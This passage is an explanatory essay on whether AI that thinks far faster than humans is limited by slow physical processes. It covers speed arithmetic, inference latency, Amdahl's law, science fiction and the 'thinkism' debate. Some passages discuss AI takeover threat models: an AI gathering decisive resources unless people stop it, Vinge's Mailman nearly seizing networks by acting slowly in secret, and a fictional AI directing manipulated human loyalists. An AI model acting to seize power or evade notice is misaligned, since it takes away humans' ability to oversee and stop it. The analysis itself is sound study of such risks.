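# Fast machine thought and slow physical action, in fiction and as a limit on what AI can do

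## What it means for a machine to think faster than the world moves

Computers do arithmetic billions of times faster than people, and today's language models write text and code faster than anyone can type. A future AI system might do everything a human mind does, thousands of times faster; the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such a mind a speed superintelligence. Its surroundings would not speed up. Human cells would still take about a day to divide, factories would still take years to build, and some drug trials would still have to follow patients for three years. How much such a machine could get done, and how dangerous it could become, depends partly on how long it would have to wait for physical processes like these. Novelists, philosophers, physicists and economists have all considered this question. It matters especially in AI safety, where some people expect speed alone to give AI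 systems a decisive advantage over humans and others expect the slowness of physical work to hold them back.

### Speed-up and subjective time

A machine's speed-up factor is how many times faster than a human it does the same thinking. Wall-clock time is time as measured by an ordinary clock in the outside world. Multiplying wall-clock time by the speed-up factor gives subjective time, which is how long a human would need to do the thinking the machine can do in that period. The term implies nothing about whether the machine has experiences.

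A mind running 10,000 times faster than a person does 2.8 hours of thinking in one second of wall-clock time, and 27 years of thinking in one day. At a million times faster, a subjective year takes about 31 seconds and a forty-year career about 21 minutes. Even a mind running ten times faster does more than two working months of thinking in a working week.

| Event | Wall-clock time | Subjective time at 10× | Subjective time at 10,000× |
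|---|---|---|---|
| One tick of a processor's clock | 1 nanosecond | – | – |
| A language model's next word or part of a word | 20 milliseconds | – | – |
| A person's reach for a cup | 1 second | 10 seconds | 2.8 hours |
| One doubling of human cells in a dish | 1 day | 10 days | 27 years |
| Construction of a large factory | 2 years | 20 years | 20,000 years |
| A late-stage clinical trial | 3 years | 30 years | 30,000 years |

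The top two rows are steps in the machine's own working, so they need no conversion. The other four are round figures, and real cases can be several times higher or lower. The spread matters most. A model that needs 20 milliseconds per word could write nearly five billion words, one after another, during a single three-year trial.

### Why clock speed misleads

The forum post *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* argues, using chips that were current around 2024, that clock speed is the wrong measure of how fast a machine thinks. People often compare it with the firing rate of synapses in the brain. Synapses typically fire between 1 and 100 times a second, and the clock of a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI models, ticks about a billion times a second. Dividing the clock speed by the firing rate gives a speed-up factor between ten million and a billion.

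A tick of the chip's clock lasts a nanosecond, too short for any useful operation to finish. Fetching a number from the nearest memory takes about 30 ticks, and from the next nearest 200 to 350. Most of a language model's computation is multiplying large grids of numbers. On the Nvidia A100 chip, even the smallest such multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds, and one that uses the chip efficiently takes about 100. A typical large model has around 100 layers with at least two multiplications in each, and every layer needs the result of the one before. Two hundred multiplications at 100 microseconds each take 20 milliseconds, which is the time to produce one token, a word or part of a word. At that rate the model produces 50 tokens a second, and each takes about 20 million ticks.

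An engineer who works on AI chips objected in the comments that this only describes how people happen to build the machines. The engineer calculated that a model with a separate circuit for every connection in the network could run one to two million times faster than the brain, but a model the size of GPT-3.5 would need roughly 300,000 times as much silicon. The reply was that a single chip large enough for a brain-sized network would measure more than a kilometre across, and light can cover a kilometre only 300,000 times a second. To get round this, the engineer suggested spreading the network over thousands of small chips with optical links between them. Nobody has built such a machine, so the million-fold speedup remains a guess about the upper limit. The engineer also called it "not a useful speed", because motors and cameras could not work fast enough to keep up.

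### One fast mind and many copies

The figure of 50 tokens a second applies to one chain of thought, in which each token depends on all the earlier ones. The same chips can work on many unrelated chains during the 20 milliseconds that each token takes. Latency is the delay between an input and the response, and throughput is the total work that all copies do per unit of time. A thousand copies of a model can read a thousand contracts in the time one copy takes to read one, which multiplies throughput by a thousand but leaves latency unchanged.

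Extra copies of an AI speed up work only if the work can be divided among them. They do not shorten the wait for a serial step, which cannot begin until an earlier step has finished. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do, makes the same distinction in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand workers could finish them in an hour. Debugging a complicated system remains a long task even with many workers, because each repair exposes faults that nobody could have looked for earlier.

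Operators can buy lower latency up to a point. Epoch AI's *Inference economics of language models* divides the time for one token into arithmetic, reading from memory, sending data between chips, and fixed delays that don't shrink with the size of the message. The fixed delays account for much of the limit on speed. Combining results across the chips of one common Nvidia machine takes 30 microseconds even if the result is a single byte. Without such delays, an operator could quadruple a model's speed for every doubling of the cost per token by spreading the work over more chips. Because of the delays, speed falls roughly as the square root of the model's size, so a model four times as large runs at about half the speed. Speed also rises only as the cube root of memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory, so doubling the speed through better memory alone takes eight times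 the bandwidth.

Newer hardware has increased throughput most when each user receives tokens quickly. The semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis measured Nvidia's GB300 system at 20 times the throughput of the older H100 chips when each user receives 40 tokens a second, and 100 times at 120 tokens a second.

### How fast the leading models are

In late 2026 the most capable models still generate text at close to the speed that the clock-speed post calculated for 2024 chips. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1*, a benchmarking firm's page on the Anthropic model released in September 2026, lists its speed as 62 tokens a second. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* lists 45 to 49 for OpenAI's model of the same month, which GPT-6.2 Astra has since replaced. One comment under the clock-speed post estimates that 50 tokens a second is perhaps 20 words a second, compared with one word a second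 for a person typing quickly, a ratio of about 20.

Typing speed is only a rough measure of thinking speed, though. Models write out long stretches of reasoning that a person would do silently, and GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort setting does this for 200 seconds before it starts to answer. Time per finished task is a better measure. METR reports that AI agents are "typically several times faster than humans" on the software tasks they complete. Much of the advantage comes from taking fewer steps, because agents often write a program in one go and have less to look up.

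Work that runs through a screen is slower. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating ordinary computer programs, against about 75 minutes for the model's predecessor. By contrast, Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 converted a codebase of 50 million lines in one day, a job that would have taken a team more than two months by hand. That is a ratio of sixty or more in calendar time, but it is hard to treat as a speed-up factor because the work splits easily, and much of the gain may come from working on many pieces at once.

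Specialised chips run models much faster. VentureBeat (2026) reported that the chipmaker Cerebras was running Kimi K2.6, a trillion-parameter model, at 981 tokens a second, 23 times the speed of the median provider. OpenAI ran a smaller coding model on Cerebras hardware at over 1,000 tokens a second (Techzine, *OpenAI swaps Nvidia for Cerebras with GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark*).

These figures suggest a speed-up factor of between a few and a few dozen for a leading model on work it can do. The factor of 10,000 used in thought experiments is hundreds of times larger.

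### Speed against quality

One reason to doubt that anyone will build systems that fast is that speed competes with quality. Developers can use the time saved by better hardware to run a larger model or a longer chain of reasoning, and a customer who wants help running a company or designing a bridge will usually prefer the better answer to the quicker one. An early example, from the discussion under the clock-speed post, is that GPT-3.5 produced each token faster than GPT-4 because it was the smaller and weaker model. If buyers keep choosing quality, the most capable systems might settle at ten or a hundred times human speed however good the chips become.

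The essay *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* argues the opposite. It describes a demonstration in which a model on Cerebras hardware wrote a program in 1.5 seconds, then lists ten ways to cut that time, including programming languages designed for models to write in, shorter chains of reasoning, chips with one model permanently wired into the circuits, and stronger cooling. Together, these could cut the time to about 10 milliseconds, by the essay's own guess. No law of nature limits machines to the speed of human thought, and the faster side in a contest may win without being cleverer. The essay acknowledges, though, that hardly anyone would need a complicated program in milliseconds. The engineering slides *Serving Intelligence* are more cautious. According to them, established technology could reach 5,000 tokens a second for each user, but 50,000 to 100,000 would need new algorithms and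 new hardware. On the typist's measure, 100,000 tokens a second would be a ratio of around 40,000.

The AI models now on sale fit the first view better. In Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models*, a ranking from late 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 leads on capability at its two highest effort settings, but GPT-6 Luna at low effort has the shortest time per task, 0.6 minutes. On the firm's index of office, coding and science tasks, GPT-6 Astra at different effort settings scores 43 at 3.1 minutes per task, 55 at 8 minutes and 57 at 19.2 minutes. Most of the improvement comes in the first five extra minutes, so even a customer who cares about quality has some reason to stop early.

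AI companies also charge customers more to run the same model faster. OpenAI sells a mode of GPT-6 Astra that runs up to twice as fast at twice the price, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 has one that runs at roughly 2.5 times its standard speed, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. All of this evidence concerns ordinary customers, however. A military, a trading firm or an AI system with its own purposes might value speed far more, and we can infer little from present prices about what they would build.

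### Amdahl's law

Even an enormous speed-up factor speeds up only the part of a job that consists of thinking. The arithmetic goes back to the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, who in 1967 was writing about programs that run on several processors at once. Let a job take one unit of time. A share p of that time goes on work that becomes k times faster, and the rest, 1 − p, goes on as before. The job now takes (1 − p) + p/k, and the overall speed-up is

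S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

In the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give the example of a three-hour shopping trip (on the page *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*). The shopper spends two hours riding a horse to the shop and back, and one hour picking out groceries. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the travel time to twelve minutes, but the hour in the shop remains, so the trip takes 1.2 hours instead of 3. In the formula, p is 2/3, k is 10 and S is 2.5.

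A faster car would not help much more. As k grows without limit, p/k shrinks to nothing and S approaches 1/(1 − p), which for the shopping trip is 3. The slow share sets the ceiling:

- If thinking takes up half of a research project, a mind of any speed can at most double its pace.
- At 90 percent the limit is 10, and a speed-up factor of 10,000 already delivers 9.99 of it.
- For a project to run 1,000 times faster, everything other than thinking must have taken up less than a thousandth of the original time.

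The formula holds for copies as well as speed, with k as the number of copies and 1 − p as the share made up of serial steps. Economists apply a similar idea to whole industries and call an essential slow task a weak link.

The law's arithmetic is correct, but applying it assumes that the fast thinker does the job in the old way, so p keeps its old value. A shopper with a year of subjective time for every hour in the shop might think of something better than walking the aisles. *If Anyone Builds It* goes on to argue that a fast mind would likewise find ways to need fewer experiments or to run them faster. Only evidence can settle whether it could do so, and for which kinds of work.

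### Only the ratio matters

In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter imagined a society of software minds, the "insiders", living in a simulated world, while ordinary humans, the "outsiders", watch. If the insiders used extra computing power to speed up themselves and their surroundings equally, they would notice no change within their world, because their conversations, weather and laboratory work would keep the same relative speeds. They could detect the change only by observing the outside world, where the outsiders would seem to slow down, though not to become more stupid.

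A speedup has noticeable effects when only the mind or only the environment gets faster. If only the environment speeds up, the mind receives more information for each decision. Hutter compares this to a worker whose slow colleagues suddenly start answering promptly. A mind that speeds up alone has more time to reflect on each observation but less new information for each decision. Its decisions should improve, but Hutter suspects a limit to how much anyone can do with limited information. The computing power could instead support more inhabitants. This would not make any individual faster, but a larger society may produce more inventions per year.

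A mind's speed therefore matters mainly relative to the speed of whatever it has to deal with, and that ratio varies by task, even for the same machine. An AI that tests its ideas in software is close to Hutter's insiders, because faster chips speed up both its thinking and its tests. When the same AI has to grow cells in a dish, the faster it thinks, the more subjective time it spends waiting. Insiders also depend on the outside world because, as Hutter notes, somebody or something has to manufacture their computers in real factories.

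### Delay, pace and power

When people say that the physical world will hold back a fast AI, they may mean any of three things.

The mildest claim is that slow physical action delays a fast AI. A plan that includes a three-week cell culture takes at least three weeks, however quickly the AI finishes the rest. This is close to a truism for any plan with a physical step, and the open question is how long the delays are.

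A stronger claim is that slow action limits how much the AI can discover or build in a year, and that beyond some point faster thinking no longer increases that amount. Amdahl's law implies such a limit only if the share of the work that is slow stays fixed. The claim fails wherever the AI can redesign the work, replace experiments with calculation, or build faster tools.

A limit on how fast an AI can act does not establish the strongest claim, which is that slow action also limits the AI's power and puts some things, such as overcoming determined human resistance, permanently out of its reach. An AI that needed ten years instead of ten days to gather decisive resources would still get them, unless people noticed and stopped it within those ten years.

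## How fiction has imagined minds that outrun their bodies and surroundings

Writers imagined minds much faster than the world around them long before electronic computers existed. H. G. Wells published a short story on the subject in 1901. Science fiction has often returned to the idea since the 1980s, usually with a machine as the fast mind. Some of these minds lose interest in people. Others have bodies and weapons as quick as their thoughts, slow themselves down to interact with the world, or get humans to do the physical work.

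Fiction is limited evidence about fast minds. An author who imagines a mind running 800 times faster than a person's can place it in a conversation or an emergency, and may notice consequences that a formula like Amdahl's law leaves out. But the author also decides whether such a mind can exist and whether its tools keep up, so the story can't test either. Stories also need events that readers can follow, so authors probably keep humans closer to the centre of the action than the premise warrants.

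### A frozen street in Folkestone

In Wells's "The New Accelerator", a physiologist named Gibberne sets out to make a stimulant that would let people think and move two or three times as fast. He intends it for doctors with difficult cases, students cramming for examinations, and duellists. The drug turns out to be far stronger. Main puts the speed-up at "a factor of a thousand or more" in *The New Accelerator*, a catalogue entry on the story.

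In *The New Accelerator* (Standard Ebooks edition), Gibberne and the narrator drink a dose together. When Gibberne lets go of his glass, it hangs in the air, because by an ordinary clock it has been falling for less than a hundredth of a second. The two men climb out of the window and stroll among the crowd on the clifftop promenade. They pass a cyclist with a frozen puff of dust behind his wheel and a bee moving through the air at a snail's pace. The band's music sounds like a slow, wheezy rattle.

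Gibberne snatches a neighbour's lapdog and runs, and his linen trousers begin to turn brown. The narrator shouts that they are moving at two or three miles a second and that the "friction of the air" is heating them like meteorites. The drug then wears off, and they drop onto the grass and scorch it. They have experienced half an hour in the time the band took to play perhaps two bars.

Wells's numbers are surprisingly consistent. Living half an hour in a second or two means a speed-up factor of roughly 1,000. A man who normally runs at four or five metres a second would then cover four or five kilometres a second, which is Wells's two or three miles. A gentle walk would become about four times the speed of sound, and the air piling up against the walker's body would get hotter by nearly 1,000 °C. Wells did miss other problems. If the glass hangs in the air, the men should too, because a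 walker whose body rose an inch in mid-step would wait more than a minute of subjective time to come down.

The heat comes from the air, so improving the drug would not remove it. Gibberne's potion speeds up muscles as well as nerves, but the two men still run into trouble they hadn't foreseen, because their surroundings don't speed up with them. Afterwards the narrator takes the drug only indoors, where he has found he can safely speed up desk work, and uses it to write the whole story in about six minutes.

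Wells also noticed that someone who moves fast enough can act unseen. When the dog falls through a lady's parasol, the man beside her blames a chair attendant, because nobody saw Gibberne throw the dog. The narrator looks forward to selling the drug in three strengths. He admits that criminals might exploit it to act unseen, but decides that this is not his responsibility.

### Minds that turn away from people

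Iain M. Banks's Culture novels describe an interstellar society run by Minds, artificial intelligences that inhabit its ships and artificial worlds. *The Machine Minds in Iain M. Banks's Culture Series* (Fetlińska, 2018) collects passages on speed from *Excession* (1996), a novel largely about the Minds. In under two seconds, a drone, one of the Culture's smaller machines, checks all its systems, scans its surroundings, reviews its situation and delivers an insightful monologue to itself. A month is "like a sequence of life sentences" for such a machine. Another drone says it never could stand humans, whom it calls "squidgy great slow lumps".

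When Banks's Minds have no ship to run and no crisis to manage, they retreat into Infinite Fun, their name for simulated universes with altered physical laws, which they invent, tinker with and live in. Fetlińska compares this with Bostrom's 2014 prediction that a speed superintelligence would rather work with digital objects and talk to other fast minds than deal with slow humans. Banks had the idea eighteen years earlier, but his agreement with Bostrom is weaker support for it than it looks, because both assume that a fast mind would find waiting unpleasant. Ordinary software waits for a network reply without discomfort, and a much cleverer program might do the same.

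Banks's Minds also stay, fighting wars and looking after billions of people who can't keep up with them. Fetlińska attributes this to feeling. She cites a passage in *Look to Windward* (2000), another Culture novel, about civilisations that tried to build "perfect" AIs with none of their makers' values, only for the AIs to abandon the material universe almost immediately. The Culture's builders gave their machines something of their own character, and the machines stayed. On this account, a Mind's speed gives it somewhere more interesting to be, but its values determine whether it leaves. Fetlińska also mentions a more modest reason for the humans in *Excession*, which is that readers would feel too estranged without them.

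In Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013), Theodore, a lonely man who writes other people's letters for a living, falls in love with Samantha, the operating system on his computer and phone. In an online copy of the screenplay, Scrite's *Her* (2024), he asks how many others she is talking to. She answers 8,316, and says she is in love with 641 of them. This shows how many conversations she can hold at once, since each person still hears from her at a normal pace. The speed of her thought comes up later, when she says goodbye before leaving with all the other operating systems. She tells him that being with him is like reading a book she loves, but so slowly that "the spaces between the words are almost infinite", and that she now lives in those spaces.

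A quieter scene illustrates slow action better. Samantha picks out the best of Theodore's old letters and emails them to a publisher. The answer takes a couple of weeks because a human editor reads the letters twice and takes them home to show his wife. Someone also has to lay out the pages and post them. Although Samantha holds thousands of conversations, she waits as long as any literary agent would. She still gets the book accepted, so the delay doesn't reduce her power in the sense used in the previous section.

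Jonze did not offer the film as a forecast. In an NPR interview, WGBH's *Spike Jonze Opens His Heart for Her* (2013), he called the film emotional and objected that the interviewer's more intellectual questions covered "only half the story". Samantha's departure works first of all as the end of a love affair. The screenplay also deals with the physical problem in a single line, when Samantha mentions that she and some others have written an upgrade to "move past matter as our processing platform". They apparently don't need anyone to manufacture their computers, as Hutter's fast insiders still did.

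### Bodies and weapons as fast as thought

The physicist Robert L. Forward explained the physical basis of fast minds in more detail in his novel *Dragon's Egg* (1980). It takes place on and around a neutron star, the collapsed core of a dead star, where gravity is 67 billion times as strong as on Earth. Its inhabitants, the cheela, weigh about as much as humans but are the size of sesame seeds. Their bodies run on nuclear reactions, which happen much faster than the chemical reactions that power ours, so the cheela live about a million times faster than people. They move and build at the same accelerated pace as they think. The star turns about five times a second, so a cheela day lasts about a fifth of a second.

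A human expedition reaches the star in 2050 and begins sending the cheela its library. The cheela live a million times faster than humans, so a sentence that takes a crew member ten seconds to say lasts nearly four months for a listener on the surface. A day of contact is about 2,700 years for the cheela. In roughly that time, which is one long shift for the crew, the cheela go from being the humans' pupils to far surpassing them. They end by leaving the humans locked stores of knowledge, to be opened as human science catches up.

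*Dragon's Egg* is the clearest picture in fiction of what happens when nothing physical holds a fast mind back. In it, one civilisation can overtake another within a day. Forward's explanation is that the cheela are fast because they consist of nuclear matter, packed into a world about 20 kilometres across. Even there, a signal travelling at the speed of light takes about a minute of cheela time to get from one side to the other. Forward's explanation limits how far the picture applies to computers and robots on Earth, which consist of ordinary atoms.

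Banks gives his warships a similar advantage in *Surface Detail* (2010). Lededje, a woman whom the Culture has brought back from the dead, travels home on a ship named *Falling Outside The Normal Moral Constraints*. Letson (2010), in *Russell Letson reviews Iain M. Banks*, considers it aptly named. With her on board, the ship fights a battle too fast for her to follow, so Demeisen, the humanlike body through which the ship talks to passengers, tells her what has happened.

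A reviewer in Strange Horizons complains that Lededje spends most of the book's second half as a "captive audience" and that Demeisen narrates the battles mainly for the readers' benefit. The criticism is fair, but it also accurately describes a human passenger's position under the book's premise. Lededje can't advise the ship or call it off, because the situation has changed by the time she understands it. People could have a say in such a battle only beforehand, when somebody designs the ship and decides what it may do by itself.

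The battle depends on weapons and engines that respond as quickly as the Mind controlling them, and on Culture ships travelling faster than light. Banks was free to assume both. Without them, the ship would still out-think its opponents, but it would spend most of the battle waiting for its shots to arrive.

### Minds that slow down

In Greg Egan's *Diaspora* (1997), fast and slow minds live side by side. By 2975, most of humanity consists of software citizens in "polises", computers that can run a mind at about 800 times human speed. The gleisners are also software, but they live in humanlike robot bodies, which Publishers Weekly's *Diaspora* describes as a direct hardware link to the physical world. They choose to run at ordinary human speed because they think it important to share a pace with the physical world, and they consider the polis citizens remote and self-absorbed. Some citizens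 are dismissive in turn, and the New Atlantis essay on the novel quotes their phrase for minds with bodies, "bacteria with spaceships".

The novel's opening chapter, *Orphanogenesis* (Egan 1997), shows how a simple preference for novelty might lead a fast mind to ignore the physical world, without boredom or contempt. A new mind, not yet aware of itself, is growing in one of the polises. Its programming rewards it for finding information with the right balance of pattern and change. Recorded pictures of lions from the library hold its attention. Later it comes across a live feed from a drone approaching real lions in East Africa, which seems "intractably frozen", and after a few tau it moves on. A tau is one second of a citizen's subjective time, or about 1.25 milliseconds of real time, so the new mind has watched the savanna for less than about a hundredth of a second. This is a better argument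 than Banks's for expecting fast minds to drift towards simulations and recordings, though a designer could presumably reward patience instead.

Polis citizens can also slow themselves down, which makes the outside world seem to speed up. Some have slowed down enough to watch continents drift. In Wells's story, Gibberne similarly hopes to follow his Accelerator with a "Retarder" that would make tedious hours feel like seconds.

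In Egan's story, astronomers then learn that two neutron stars are about to collide and that the radiation will strike Earth in four days. Two citizens, Yatima and Inoshiro, borrow gleisner bodies to warn the fleshers, who still have biological bodies, and offer them a place in the polises. Four days at full polis speed comes to almost nine years, long enough to prepare an answer to every objection. But this does little good, because the fleshers have to hear the warning and debate it at their own pace, and many suspect a trick. The burst destroys the atmosphere, and most of those who stayed outside the polises die.

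The slow step in that episode is gaining trust. Yatima can't speed it up by thinking faster, and arriving with superhuman preparation might even make a visitor look more suspicious. Arguments about fast AI often treat machinery and biology as the limits on speed. Egan's example suggests that needing people's agreement is another, though this may not apply to an AI that doesn't need it.

Dennis E. Taylor's Bobiverse novels, beginning with *We Are Legion (We Are Bob)* (2016), are more cheerful. Bob is a software engineer who dies and wakes up as the mind of a space probe that can build copies of itself. He and his copies can change how fast they think, which they call their frame rate. They speed up in a fight so that they can plan between one movement of a missile and the next. They can slow down on a voyage between stars so that the years seem to pass quickly, and they keep to human speed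 when they talk to humans.

The Bobs can't speed up their equipment the way they can speed up their thinking. They build nearly everything with 3D printers that assemble objects from individual atoms, and they never have enough printers. When they try to rescue the survivors of a war on Earth, they have to choose between printing ships to carry people away and printing what will keep people alive in the meantime. Thinking faster gives a Bob more time to consider the choice. Thinking slower makes the wait feel shorter, but it also makes him easier to surprise. Neither makes the printing finish sooner, and the only thing that really helps is having more printers.

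### A machine that works through people

The television series *Person of Interest* (2011–2016) is about the Machine, a surveillance AI that sends a small group of people in New York to prevent crimes. In the episode "If-Then-Else", broadcast on 6 January 2015, its enemy Samaritan, an AI with fewer scruples, crashes the stock market. According to Person of Interest Wiki's *If-Then-Else*, the Machine's team has to go to the servers beneath the New York Stock Exchange to install software that will stop the collapse. The mission is a trap, and Samaritan's gunmen pin the team down in a break room. The four team members have to get down a corridor to repair damage that Samaritan did electronically.

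Nerdophiles' *Person of Interest If-Then-Else Recap* (2015) gives the Machine just over six minutes to find a way out. It simulates one plan after another, and viewers see three of them, which Doux Reviews' *Person of Interest* (2015) sets out by number:

- **Option 336,742** sends two of the team to the server room and two to secure the escape route. Finch, the Machine's creator, dies.
- **Option 506,738** swaps the pairs. Reese and Root, another two of the team, die.
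- **Option 833,333** keeps everyone together, and gives them a 2.07 percent chance of survival.

The Machine picks the last plan because it has run out of time. If the numbers count plans it actually simulated, it tested more than 2,000 a second.

Even at that rate, the Machine can't try everything. In flashbacks, Finch teaches it chess and tells it that there are more possible games than atoms in the universe. As time runs out, the Machine speeds up its simulations by leaving out detail. In the last one, the characters describe their lines instead of delivering them, so one of Reese's threats becomes "Coolly delivered sadistic warning". According to the fan wiki, this shows how well the Machine knows its team. The joke also reflects a real trade-off, since a cruder simulation runs faster but leaves more out.

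People then have to carry out the plan. The Machine's instructions reach the team through Root's earpiece, as The A.V. Club's *Person Of Interest* points out, so a mind that weighs thousands of plans a second has to pass on its conclusions at the speed of speech. Gunfire wounds Reese and Root, and Doux Reviews records the odds of survival falling to around 1.3 percent. They rise to 20.53 percent when Shaw, a colleague who was meant to be handling a bomber on the subway, arrives through the air ducts. The lift to safety won't move until somebody presses a button on the far side of the hallway, and Samaritan's people shoot Shaw when she crosses to it.

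Human helpers do things for the Machine that a robot arm would not. Shaw, for example, turns up without being part of the plan and sees for herself what the situation requires. Because helpers use their own judgment, they might also refuse or change sides, so the Machine depends on their loyalty. Jonathan Nolan, the show's creator, described its premise in io9's *Forget Skynet* as two AIs "manipulating small teams of loyalist humans, to do their bidding".

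This arrangement needs less new technology than any other in these stories. The Machine needs cameras, telephones and people who will listen to it. In *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a narrative, AI systems also direct human workers. In Semafor's *Jonathan Nolan’s Person of Interest predicted AI*, Nolan says he wouldn't credit the show with "any particular gift for prophecy", because the pieces were already there to see. The doubtful part of the premise is probably the simulation. To predict what Fusco, the team's police detective, will say in a gunfight, the Machine would need a far better model of him than anyone has of any person.

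### When the machine is the slow side

In some stories the machine thinks more slowly than the people it deals with. Vernor Vinge's novella *True Names* (1981) follows a circle of hackers who meet in a shared virtual world. One of them, the Mailman, never joins a live conversation and answers the others' messages only after a long delay. Two of the hackers wonder whether he is an alien in the outer solar system, so far away that signals take hours each way.

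Vinge's Mailman is a program left over from a government security project that has grown unnoticed inside the world's computer networks. It can't simulate a convincing human personality fast enough to chat, so it replies slowly, and the delay disguises what it is. It still comes close to taking over the networks on which governments and armies depend, because it works slowly in secret and has access to systems that were already widely connected. If such a program is possible, a low speed-up factor doesn't guarantee safety, and how fast an AI thinks matters less than what it can reach without anyone noticing.

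In Egan's *Permutation City* (1994), the minds are slower than their surroundings. In the middle of the 21st century, people can have their brains scanned and go on living as software, but the best computers available run these Copies at only a seventeenth of normal speed, so an hour of thought takes seventeen hours outside. Poorer Copies run slower still, because they have to bid against everyone else for computing power. Some join Slow Clubs, whose members all agree to run at the speed of the slowest so that they can talk to each other. To a Copy, markets and laws in the outside world seem to change overnight. In Yudkowsky's short story "That Alien Message", humanity is instead the fast side of an exchange with very slow aliens.

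The stories that give figures, or enough detail to work one out, are a long way apart:

| Story | Approximate speed-up factor | Subjective time in one ordinary day |
|---|---|---|
| *Permutation City*, the fastest Copies | 1/17 | 1.4 hours |
| *Diaspora*, gleisners | 1 | 1 day |
| *Diaspora*, polis citizens | 800 | 2.2 years |
| "The New Accelerator" | 1,000 | 2.7 years |
| *Dragon's Egg*, cheela | 1,000,000 | 2,700 years |

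Today's language models do the work they can do at a few times to a few dozen times human speed, which puts them between the gleisners and the polis citizens. Egan's Copies are slow because their computers have to imitate a brain and a body in detail. Language models don't do this, so we can't judge from their speed whether his guess about brain simulations was good. He wrote the two novels within three years of each other and chose speeds that suited their stories, 1/17 of human speed for the Copies and 800 times human speed for the polis citizens.

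### Minds that take years to raise

Ted Chiang's novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010) is about a different limit. A company sells digients, software animals that live in a virtual world and learn from the people who look after them. Ana, a former zookeeper, trains them, and when the company fails she keeps one named Jax. Most customers lose interest, but Ana and a few others spend years teaching their digients to read, settling their quarrels, and raising money to keep them running as their virtual world becomes obsolete.

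In Ted Chiang's novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects*, a computer could run Jax, a digital being called a digient, faster at any time. But Jax learns from dealing with people, and people answer at human speed. When enthusiasts leave digients to themselves on fast machines, hoping that a new culture will develop, the digients run wild. Near the end, a company wants AI workers with the abilities of an adult but doesn't want to raise them. Ana, who is raising Jax, concludes that this is impossible because "experience is algorithmically incompressible". Twenty years' worth of common sense takes twenty years to acquire. Chiang makes the same argument in his notes on the story. He writes that producing a useful human being takes about two decades of steady effort, and that he saw no reason why teaching an artificial one should go any faster.

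The newborn mind in *Diaspora* has a vocabulary of ten thousand words after about ten minutes, most of which it has spent browsing a library. Language models are closer to Egan's version than to Chiang's. Developers train them in months on text that people took centuries to write, and the resulting models can program and hold a conversation. That text records experience people have already had, and a computer can read it as fast as its chips allow. Chiang's argument still has some force for things nobody has written down, such as how a particular person behaves over ten years of friendship, or whether a new kind of mind stays trustworthy as its circumstances change.

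Chiang also saw that copying gets round the delay, and his characters are troubled that a digient that took years to raise can be copied in moments. A company that makes virtual sexual partners offers money for the right to copy the digients and alter what the copies want. It would get the results of years of patient upbringing at once, in as many copies as it could sell.

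## Whether thinking can replace experiment and action

Two years before Chiang argued that experience can't be hurried, Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, made a similar argument about science. In *Thinkism*, a 2008 post on his blog The Technium, he coined the title word for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He argued that discoveries need experiments, and that many experiments take just as long however clever the scientist is. His critics mostly agree that some experiments are unavoidable, but they think a far more capable mind would need fewer and could speed up many of those it still needed.

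### Kelly's case

Kelly was answering people who expected a smarter-than-human AI to transform the world within days. In the scenario he quotes, the AI works out in a few hours how to design proteins and emails orders to a dozen laboratories. Two days later a courier delivers proteins that assemble themselves into a tiny machine for building better machines. Kelly thinks a smarter-than-human AI may well exist by 2045, but he expects "not much" to happen the day after it appears.

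His reason is that thinking can't supply facts nobody has observed. The scientific literature doesn't explain how cells age, so even the cleverest reader won't find the explanation there. Experiments on living things take days, months or years because cell metabolism sets their pace. Unless somebody builds a collider, particle physicists a thousand times smarter than today's "will know nothing new". A simulated cell can run faster than a real one, but researchers still have to check it against real cells at the real cells' speed.

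In *The Thinkism Fallacy*, a later post on The Technium, Kelly adds that imagination and persistence often achieve more than raw intelligence. This point is weaker, since a machine that repeats an experiment ten thousand times may be more persistent than any scientist.

Kelly is surely right that thinking cannot replace experiment for facts that nobody has observed. It is harder to know which facts those are, because the literature may contain answers that no one has put together. Kelly also tells readers that they "can relax", even though he expects AI to speed up discovery significantly. His argument allows for an AI that does fifty years of research in five, which would be worrying.

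### Late inventions and quick experiments

A reply, *Think Twice* (2013), splits the dispute into two questions: how much evidence a given mind needs to reach a conclusion, and whether experiments can be run faster than people now run them.

As evidence, it lists inventions that appeared long after people had what they needed to make them. The Romans could have made a hot-air balloon, but the first recorded flight was in 1783. Greek craftsmen built the Antikythera mechanism, a bronze calculator with about 30 gears, around 100 BC, and nobody built anything as complex for another 1,400 years.

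Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic and used to do research in biology, gives a more recent example in *Machines of Loving Grace*. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, a feature of bacterial DNA, but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes. Better analysis of existing data might have shortened that delay by years, but not eliminated it. In 2005 several groups realised, by comparing sequences already in databases, that CRISPR might be part of an immune system against viruses. Experiments on living bacteria were needed to confirm this two years later, and more experiments were needed to make the editing tool.

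*Think Twice* also cites a study in which half the participants recognised Napoleon from a portrait of 6 by 7 pixels, or about 168 bits. They could do this because they already knew his face. Someone who had never seen it would learn almost nothing about his appearance from the same portrait. A little data can be enough to pick out one of a set of known possibilities, but it is much less useful when the right answer isn't in the set.

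*Think Twice* proposes making experiments faster and smaller, running them in parallel, and choosing them better. One screening machine already tests 1,536 chemical compounds at once, using 23 billionths of a litre of each. The paper also suggests repeating Galileo's falling-weight experiment with a grain of diamond the size of a cell. A fall of a hundredth of a millimetre takes about 1.4 milliseconds, while a fall from the top of the Leaning Tower of Pisa takes more than three seconds, so over two thousand small drops fit into the time of one large one. But shrinking an experiment doesn't always save time. For example, a cell divides no faster in a tiny dish than in a large one.

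### The aliens who were too slow

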